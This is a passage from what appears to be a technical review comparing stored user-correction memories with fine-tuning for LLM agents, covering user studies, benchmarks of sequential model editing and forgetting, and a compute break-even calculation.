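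All 12 developers wanted to see and edit the memory the agent was actually using. The paper's tool, also called MemoSync, lets them do so. The agent proposes each new memory, and the developer approves or edits it and decides whether it applies to one session, one project or all of their work. The tool also shows which memories the agent has selected for a request, so the developer can change the selection.

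In an experiment, 132 participants each built two pieces of software over four sessions. Some used MemoSync, while others used an automatic memory or a text file they maintained themselves. The MemoSync group performed significantly better on the tasks, and on average its members' expectations matched the memory's contents most closely. They did more checking and editing but didn't report a heavier workload. Nine developers then used the tool on their own projects for a week and fitted it into their normal work.

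This is good evidence for letting users see and edit what the agent remembers. It fits the finding by Mao and colleagues that editing a mistaken note works better than taking the claim back in conversation. The experiment doesn't show how many errors a memory prevents, because every group had one.

### A search tool that reuses every correction

STAIS, an academic search tool that Momeni and Hoeber (2026) tested on students in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, has the simplest design. The student saves papers and Wikipedia articles to a workspace, and GPT-4o-mini summarises each group of them in bullet points, which the student can rewrite. Whenever the tool regenerates a summary, it puts the saved corrections for that workspace into the prompt, without a retriever or a gate, and tells the model to use the new wording exactly and leave out the old. This is sensible for a handful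 of corrections to one project, but it also preserves any mistakes the student introduces.

The study had 36 computer science students research security problems in internet routing, in two sessions a week apart. Half used STAIS and half wrote their own notes. In the second session, the STAIS group got back to work sooner (after 55 seconds instead of 95). Their final write-ups covered more concepts (10.6 on average against 8.1) but drew fewer connections between them (2.7 against 4.5). The study compared machine-written summaries with note-taking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of saving corrections.

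The researchers did count the corrections, and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose of the correction | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a claim with no basis in its source | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Fix a claim that departs from its source | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow an overly broad claim | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Put the point in the student's own terms | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Add a connection between sources | 0.3 | 0.6 |
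| **Total per student** | **2.9** | **5.4** |

More than half of these corrections concern accuracy, a far larger share than in UXBench Pro. This is probably because each bullet in STAIS cites its sources and a built-in fact-checker flags doubtful claims, which makes factual errors easy to find. But when two experts reviewed a sample of the checker's verdicts, it was right about only 68% of the claims it had marked as contradicted, so a student who trusts it could save a false correction.

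The number of corrections per student nearly doubled in the second session, but this doesn't by itself show that the memory failed, because students also added new sources, ran the fact-checker almost twice as often and regenerated summaries more often (4.7 times instead of 3.1). They fixed 0.39 baseless claims per regenerated summary in the first session and 0.45 in the second. Nothing here suggests that errors became rarer, but the study wasn't designed to test this, which would have required counting how often claims came back after a student had corrected them.

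### A personal assistant with an undo button

Reglos, a personal assistant with a long-term memory, gives users more control than most. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that makes the assistant, report in *Reglos* that users can inspect, correct, delete or undo any memory in its app. When a user's preference changes, the system marks the old version as out of date but keeps it, with a link to the messages it came from.

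When a user asks the system to forget something, it stops using the matching facts but keeps the request itself and shows it to the model with an instruction not to rely on it. An earlier version stored the message "please forget that I take sertraline" as a point of emphasis, because the prompt that extracts memories treated it as a request to remember. Users might not have noticed this error. That version answered none of nine development questions about forgetting correctly, and the repaired version answered eight.

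On PersonaMem-v2, a test of whether assistants respect users' changing preferences, Reglos scored 67.7%, compared with 53.8% for the best of three rival memory systems. Of 159 wrong Reglos answers traced during development, 48% came from conversations that had never contained the necessary fact. In 31%, the model had the evidence in its prompt but still chose wrongly. In 16%, the system had failed to save the fact, and in 4% it had saved the fact but not retrieved it. So poor use of evidence in the prompt caused about 60% of the errors that a memory could have prevented. This agrees with the earlier tests of coding agents and tool users.

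All of these scores come from benchmarks, not from people using the app. The app records when users correct, delete or undo a memory, and Yang and colleagues say their next step is to learn from those events.

### Do errors come back less often in practice?

None of these logs, user studies or product reports measures how often an error returns after its correction is saved. Widely used products include memory features, which shows that developers expect the features to help, and perhaps that users like them, but isn't evidence that they lower error rates.

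The closest thing to field data on repeated errors comes from Tang and colleagues, who compared consecutive sessions in the same code repository. The later session had at least one breakdown 51.9% of the time when the earlier one did, and 33.6% of the time when it didn't. The same kinds of breakdown also tended to recur. When both sessions had breakdowns, mistakes in running commands carried over about four times as often as expected by chance, and faulty code 1.6 times as often.

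Either agents that forget their corrections or a difficult project that causes trouble every week would produce this pattern. The logs don't show which is the cause, because they don't record which corrections the agents had saved. They also don't show when developers fix a repeated mistake themselves without commenting on it.

Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The agents' underlying models were also improving over that period, so the decline can't be attributed to memory features without better evidence. A growing share of the remaining breakdowns involved an agent violating an explicit instruction, the kind of error a saved rule is supposed to prevent.

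## Direct comparisons with fine-tuning

Coding agents often break rules that are already in their prompts, so fine-tuning on those rules might work better. A fair test would apply retrieval and fine-tuning to the same frozen model, using the same corrections, and then test both on the same new queries. It would repeat this with different numbers of corrections, because the method that works better with 50 may work worse with 5,000. It would also measure each method's cost and how many previously correct answers it makes wrong. The closest studies each omit part of this test.

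### Facts in the prompt or in the weights

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares keeping 50 facts in the prompt, each written as a short text, with several ways of moving them into the weights. The models almost always got these facts wrong beforehand. The texts total only 809 tokens, so they all fit in the prompt, and the comparison doesn't test the retrieval that a large feedback memory would need.

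Of the methods that change weights, FT-M is a narrow form of fine-tuning that adjusts a single matrix. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are model editors, and AlphaEdit limits its changes to directions that shouldn't disturb existing knowledge. Cortex, the team's own method, has three steps:

1. The frozen model reads a fact and writes questions for which the fact would matter. It then answers them with the fact still in view.
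2. A copy of the model receives the same questions without the fact. Training adjusts the copy until its probabilities for each next word are close to those of the model that can see the fact.
3. Only a small set of new weights changes during this training. One version of Cortex adds low-rank matrices, as LoRA does, and the other adds new channels to some of the model's layers.

The training also includes general questions with the model's original answers, which helps to keep those answers the same. For each fact, the test had a direct question, a reworded one, one that required a further inference, and one about a nearby fact that should not change. These are the percentages of right answers for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

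| Method | Direct | Reworded | Inference | Average of the three | Nearby fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no facts | 3.7 | 4.3 | 20.0 | 9.3 | 41.4 |
| All 50 facts in the prompt | 99.7 | 97.7 | 66.9 | 88.1 | 42.6 |
| FT-M | 24.3 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 22.5 | 39.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 35.7 | 29.7 | 49.1 | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| MEMIT | 40.0 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 41.7 | 36.9 |
| Cortex, new channels | 94.3 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 79.1 | 31.4 |
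| Cortex, low-rank | 93.1 | 89.4 | 60.0 | 80.9 | 37.4 |

The prompt scored highest in every column. On three other models, it beat the better version of Cortex by 12 to 17 points on average. Qwen2.5 averaged 88.1 whether the prompt contained all 50 facts or only the relevant one, so the other 49 did no harm.

Zhang and colleagues summarise each result as the share of the prompt's benefit that training recovers:

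(score after training − original score) / (score with the facts in the prompt − original score)

For low-rank Cortex, this is (80.9 − 9.3) / (88.1 − 9.3), or about 91%. If a retriever finds the right fact with probability r, and the model otherwise answers as it did before, a memory gains r times the full benefit. On these questions, a memory would therefore beat Cortex if its retriever succeeded more than 91% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, where Cortex recovered less, the threshold is 78%. TeachMe's keyword search succeeded only 51% of the time on its science questions, so a memory with a bad retriever could easily do worse than Cortex.

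Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on Cortex's practice questions and answers, and it recovered 91.9% of the benefit, slightly more than either version of Cortex. FT-M's poor score therefore shouldn't count against fine-tuning in general. For these facts, good practice questions seem to matter more than where the new weights go. A study that fine-tuned on a bare list of corrections would probably overstate how well the memory compares with fine-tuning.

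The choice of texts also favoured prompting, because the team adapted the wording to each model where necessary so that the text clearly helped when it was in the prompt. This is sensible in a study of how to train that benefit into the weights, but it leaves out corrections that don't change a model's behaviour when prompted, where training might help most.

### Forgetting after repeated updates

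Users' corrections arrive one at a time, and applying them in sequence damages a model's weights more than applying them in a single batch. After 50 sequential fact edits, Qwen2.5 averaged 18.8% with FT-M, about 31% with the best of the older editors, 72.7% with low-rank Cortex, and 79.3% with the new channels. The channel version also kept 99.8% of the model's original performance on other questions.

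The older methods caused damage that barely showed in general test scores. With FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, 86 to 91% of answers about the edited facts got stuck repeating themselves or ran to the length limit, but the same models still solved about 94% of grade-school maths problems.

Cortex prevents most forgetting by keeping up to 100 of its earlier practice questions and repeating as many as 50 of them with each new fact. Without this repetition, accuracy on earlier facts after 25 further edits was 40.5% for the channel version and 8.0% for the low-rank one, compared with over 96% for both with it. Training had never changed the weights that held those facts, but the later additions still changed the answers. By the end of the sequence, learning one fact took 30 passes over as many as 68 examples, or about 2,000 example readings, whereas a feedback memory would have stored a line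 of text.

An ordinary LoRA adapter trained with the same practice questions still answered about 94% of direct and reworded questions after training on all 50 facts. But its score on questions that needed a further inference fell from 33.8% just after each edit to 19.1%, the same as the unedited model's score.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, followed forgetting for longer. They made up to 500 edits in sequence to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and after every tenth edit they tested all the earlier ones. One set of edits changed isolated facts, such as the age of an invented person. AlphaEdit retained by far the most of these:

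| Model | Earlier facts still right | Change when reworded | Edits until accuracy halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 27.5% | −5 points | 39 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.3% | −16 points | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5% | −56 points | 452 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9% | −93 points | over 500 |

The apparent success on DeepSeek-R1 came almost entirely from memorised wording. The model could give someone's age when the question matched the one in the edit, but almost never otherwise. This would be of little use for corrections, since people rarely repeat a question word for word.

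The other three editors retained less than 7% of the isolated facts on every model. One of them was WISE, which still functioned after 3,000 edits according to the earlier work on scaling laws. Gu and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software package, which might explain part of the difference. Results were better on multiple-choice questions about who had interacted with whom in a simulated social network. For example, UltraEdit retained 51 to 76%, although guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

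Gu and colleagues' test did not include an external memory. Adding text to a memory doesn't degrade the text already stored, but it does add entries that could be retrieved instead. In Shepard's experiment on outdated facts, retrieval kept about 69% of its initial success rate when the number of updates grew from 1 to 512. That experiment used harder questions and a different model than Gu and colleagues' test, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which kind of store lasts longer.

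Some editors store their changes separately instead of overwriting the original weights. SERAC, from 2022, uses a second model to answer the queries that an edit affects. Two later methods, GRACE and WISE, respectively look up a stored change and switch to a side memory. All three have to determine when a change applies, much as a feedback memory's gate does. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that Cortex needs no such step, but without one, nothing stops a change from affecting queries it shouldn't.

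### Skills, habits and side effects

Zhang and colleagues tested programming as well as facts, using documentation for 15 new Python packages, about 5,150 tokens in all. Qwen2.5 solved 25.3% of the problems without the documentation, 57.4% after the better version of Cortex, and 68.9% with the documentation in the prompt, which again gave the best result.

Training worked better than prompting in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Qwen2.5 completed 59.2% of the games unaided, 84.6% with a summary of past experience in its prompt, and 93.0% after training. The comparison is uneven because the training data also included successful past games, which the prompt did not. But the result suggests a remedy for rules that a model often ignores. A developer could have the model answer many times with the rule in the prompt, then train it on only the answers that follow the rule. Training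 on all the answers would reproduce the failures too.

The worst side effect in the study occurred in the same game. Low-rank Cortex raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 5.2% to 93.0%, but the model's score fell from 86.6% to 36.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 71.4% to zero on competition maths. The channel version reached 89.6% in the game and lost only about four points on MMLU, so a comparison based on the game alone would have favoured the low-rank version despite its much larger losses elsewhere.

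Text in the prompt can also do harm. When the researchers left the household summary in Qwen2.5's prompt during unrelated questions, its MMLU score fell from 81.7% to 68.9%, slightly below its score after training. A gate would fix this by leaving the summary out when it isn't relevant. A trained model has no equivalent fix unless the developer keeps the adapter separate and can switch it off.

The results also seem to depend on how broadly a new behaviour should apply. For a persona meant to affect every reply, training recovered about 95 to 100% of the prompt's effect on two models, with almost no loss of fluency, the only side effect checked in that test. Refusing to discuss one particular person or thing was harder to confine to that subject. The trained models learned to refuse, but their scores on closely related subjects fell by roughly 9 to 20 points, while general reasoning barely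 changed.

The most direct comparison for corrections in plain words is still Stephan and colleagues' experiment on Mistral 7B. The model followed a remark more closely when it was in the prompt than when it was trained in with their method, C3PO, but the prompt also changed far more of the answers that should have stayed the same. That disadvantage may have shrunk if newer models are better at judging when a remark is relevant, as the BenchPreS results with an added instruction suggest.

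### Training on a user's history

Past behaviour can show what a user wants without any complaint. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, used records of this kind for seven tasks, such as predicting a user's rating from the text of a review. Retrieval put the user's four most similar past records in the prompt. The alternative was a LoRA adapter for each task. The four tasks with a single right answer gave these accuracies:

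| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the user cited | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |
| Movie tags | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| News categories | 25.6% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Ratings | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

The adapter also beat retrieval on the three writing tasks, so it scored higher on six of the seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. Using both was best on all seven. But the researchers had trained these adapters on other users' records. This training taught the model the task, including which labels to use and how to phrase an answer, and nothing about the person asking. Retrieval gave the model a little information about the person and only four examples from which to work out the task. The result is useful to a developer with data from many users, but it doesn't compare two ways of using the same corrections.

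The citation task shows that fine-tuning and retrieval can complement each other. Retrieved records added 4.9 points for the original model and 18.0 for the fine-tuned one. Training seems to have taught the model how to use the records. A developer could perhaps also fine-tune a model to follow corrections retrieved from the feedback memory, while keeping the corrections outside the weights.

Geyko and colleagues then trained a second adapter on each user's own history, on top of the task adapter. This time the prompt contained one retrieved record both with and without the personal adapter. The personal adapter raised accuracy on movie tags from 36.1% to 48.8%. Training on another user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from using the user's own history. The other six tasks improved slightly or not at all.

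Even the gain for movies was smaller for a typical user. It was 3.0 points when averaged over users instead of queries, because a few heavy users supplied many of the queries. When the experiment was repeated on the phone, users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average, and the eight with 100 or more gained 17. This fits the idea that training helps more as evidence accumulates. However, the researchers didn't try putting more of the history in the prompt. The median history had 36 records, many of which might have fitted, so the adapter may have beaten only a rather weak form of memory.

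### Learning from likes

Ai and colleagues added a fine-tuning baseline to one part of MemoryBench. They considered ordinary fine-tuning poorly suited to verbal feedback, so they trained LoRA adapters on first answers that the simulated user had "liked" or copied. The memory systems stored whole dialogues that contained the same actions, and they had up to twice as many of them. The frozen model was Qwen3-8B, and higher scores are better:

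| Method | Academic, liked | Academic, copied | Law, liked | Law, copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 71.5 | 71.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.9 | 71.4 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Best plain retrieval | 69.5 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Best specialised memory | 71.1 | 68.6 | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Fine-tuning did not lower scores on academic tasks, whereas every memory system did. In law, plain retrieval did better than fine-tuning, particularly with liked answers, but it had more examples. Fine-tuning gained 1.9 points from 221 liked answers and retrieval gained 3.9 from 394 dialogues, which is about 0.01 points per example for both. The table also favors retrieval slightly because it shows the best of four versions.

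The adapters learned only from first answers that the model could already produce, not from corrections, which may be why they changed so little. The memory systems used dialogues of up to three turns, which could also include the user's comments and the model's revised answers. In law, 173 of the 394 liked dialogues received the like for an answer after the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning or a memory would make better use of the same verbal correction.

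Every study compared its methods on the same model, but they did less well on the other requirements:

| Study | Same corrections for both methods | Numbers of corrections | Side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, facts | Yes | 1 and 50 | Average scores | Size of new weights |
| Stephan and colleagues | Yes | 1 at a time | Yes | Number of training examples |
| Geyko and colleagues, task adapters | No, other users' records | One amount | No | Prompt length |
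| Geyko and colleagues, personal adapters | Only one record in the prompt | By length of history | No | Time and energy |
| Ai and colleagues, likes | No, and no verbal feedback for fine-tuning | One amount per action | No | Memory systems only |
| Gu and colleagues | No memory tested | Up to 500 | Fluency | No |

The first two rows are the best evidence, and neither covers more than 50 corrections at once. Zhang and colleagues also tested new questions about the same facts, so their results don't show whether correcting one fact helps with another.

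### When each method should win

There seems little reason to train on a few dozen corrections if the model follows them in the prompt. They fit without a retriever and take effect immediately, and in the test with 50 facts, putting them in the prompt worked better than every change to the weights. With thousands of corrections, the retriever becomes the weak point, and the 91% figure roughly indicates the standard it has to meet. Training also has trouble with thousands of corrections, as the forgetting results show. Chlon and Huang's small regression model did eventually learn more from training than from its prompt, but that result doesn't show when training would overtake prompting for corrections written in words.

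Facts usually belong in the memory, because they are easier to retrieve than advice and a developer can replace a wrong date without changing anything else. Where to put style feedback is less clear. A retriever will often miss a rule such as "Keep replies short", but one short rule can stay in the prompt permanently. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a style that takes many examples to convey, such as one person's way of tagging films, or for a rule that the model keeps breaking even when the rule is in the prompt.

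Memory has a strong advantage over fine-tuning when rules change, because someone can edit or delete a line of text in a moment. Ding and colleagues point out that weights have no built-in way to mark one update as deleted, trace it to its source or undo it. Developers can keep adapters separate and record what went into each one, but removing one correction from an adapter trained on 500 still means retraining or another edit. Removing the whole adapter could also disrupt any later adapters trained on top of it.

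The choice between memory and fine-tuning also depends on how often a correction applies. A rule about one client's annual report may apply to three queries a year. Training on it risks making other answers worse for very little benefit, whereas storing it in memory adds almost no computation until it is retrieved. A rule that applies to every query adds the same text to every prompt if it is kept in memory, and after enough queries, training the model once takes less computation.

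### A break-even calculation

Let reading one token in the prompt cost one unit. Training on one token with LoRA costs about three, because the computer runs the model forwards, runs it backwards, and usually repeats the forward calculation to save space. If the training set has S tokens, training makes P passes over it, and the memory adds m tokens to each query, training pays for itself after

3 · S · P / m queries

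Suppose there are 500 corrections. The developer generates ten practice examples of 100 tokens for each, which makes 500,000 tokens, and adds the same amount of general material to protect old answers. Ten passes over this million tokens cost 30 million units. Suppose also that each stored correction takes 50 tokens, including the question that prompted it. The answer then depends heavily on how the memory uses the prompt:

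| What the prompt contains | Cost per query | Break-even | One user, 50 queries a day | Product, 1 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved corrections | 150 | 200,000 queries | 11 years | 5 hours |
| All 500, read from a cache at a tenth of the cost | 2,500 | 12,000 queries | 8 months | 17 minutes |
| All 500, read afresh | 25,000 | 1,200 queries | 24 days | 2 minutes |

For one person with a working retriever, training is unlikely to save as much computation as it uses. For a popular product, the savings exceed the computation used in training almost immediately, provided the same corrections suit all its users. The figures scale with the number of training passes, and Zhang and colleagues used 10 to 200 for their batches of facts. If the model were retrained every month, each run would have to save as much computation as it used within that month.

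These sums don't include labor. At a price of $1 per million prompt tokens, the training run costs $30. If an engineer then spends four hours at $100 an hour checking that the new model hasn't lost any abilities, the total is $430, and the break-even point with retrieval rises from 200,000 queries to about 2.9 million. The example also assumes that the trained model no longer needs the memory. Geyko and colleagues got their best results by using training and memory together, in which case training would improve the answers but the prompts would still include the retrieved text.

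The memory also has running costs, which some designs make much higher than necessary. Ding and colleagues describe one comparison in which plain retrieval equalled the accuracy of the most accurate system at less than an eighth of the total cost of the heaviest one.

Geyko and colleagues measured that training on an iPhone 17 Pro used about 0.04 joules per token. Training an adapter for a history of 405 reviews took 1.74 hours and 26.2 kilojoules, nearly half a battery charge. If reading a token takes a third as much energy as training on it, and four retrieved reviews add 400 tokens, retrieval adds about 5.3 joules per query. Retrieval would then have used as much energy as training the adapter after roughly 4,900 queries, or about three months at 50 queries a day, by which time the user will have written more reviews.

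### Memory first, training later

A developer can use both stored feedback and fine-tuning. Madaan and colleagues intended MemPrompt's memory to correct errors between training runs and to supply data for the next run. Cortex can produce such data without asking users for the right answers, because the model writes its own answers from the text of the correction.

A new correction would go into the feedback memory and take effect immediately. The system would record when it used the correction and whether the user complained again. After some weeks, the developer could consider training the model on the corrections that come up often, haven't changed, and fix more answers than they spoil. A correction that only one user wants could go into that user's adapter, or stay in the memory if it rarely comes up.

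Training on a correction too early would be a mistake even if it required few resources, because a false claim or a misunderstood preference is easier to find and remove from stored text than from a model's weights. Waiting also produces useful training data. Stephan and colleagues needed examples of where a remark should not apply, and a memory in use collects them whenever a user objects to a misapplied rule.

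Before releasing the new weights, the developer should test them without the stored corrections in the prompt, using reworded questions, questions that need a further inference, and a good sample of questions the old model answered correctly. ForgetBench shows why testing only the original questions isn't enough, and the collapse of GPT-OSS-20B's maths score shows why testing only the target task isn't either. If the new model passes, the system can stop adding those corrections to the prompt, but it should keep their text with a link to the training run that used them. When a fact changes, a new correction in the memory can then override what the model learned until the next training run, though the developer would need to check that the model follows it.
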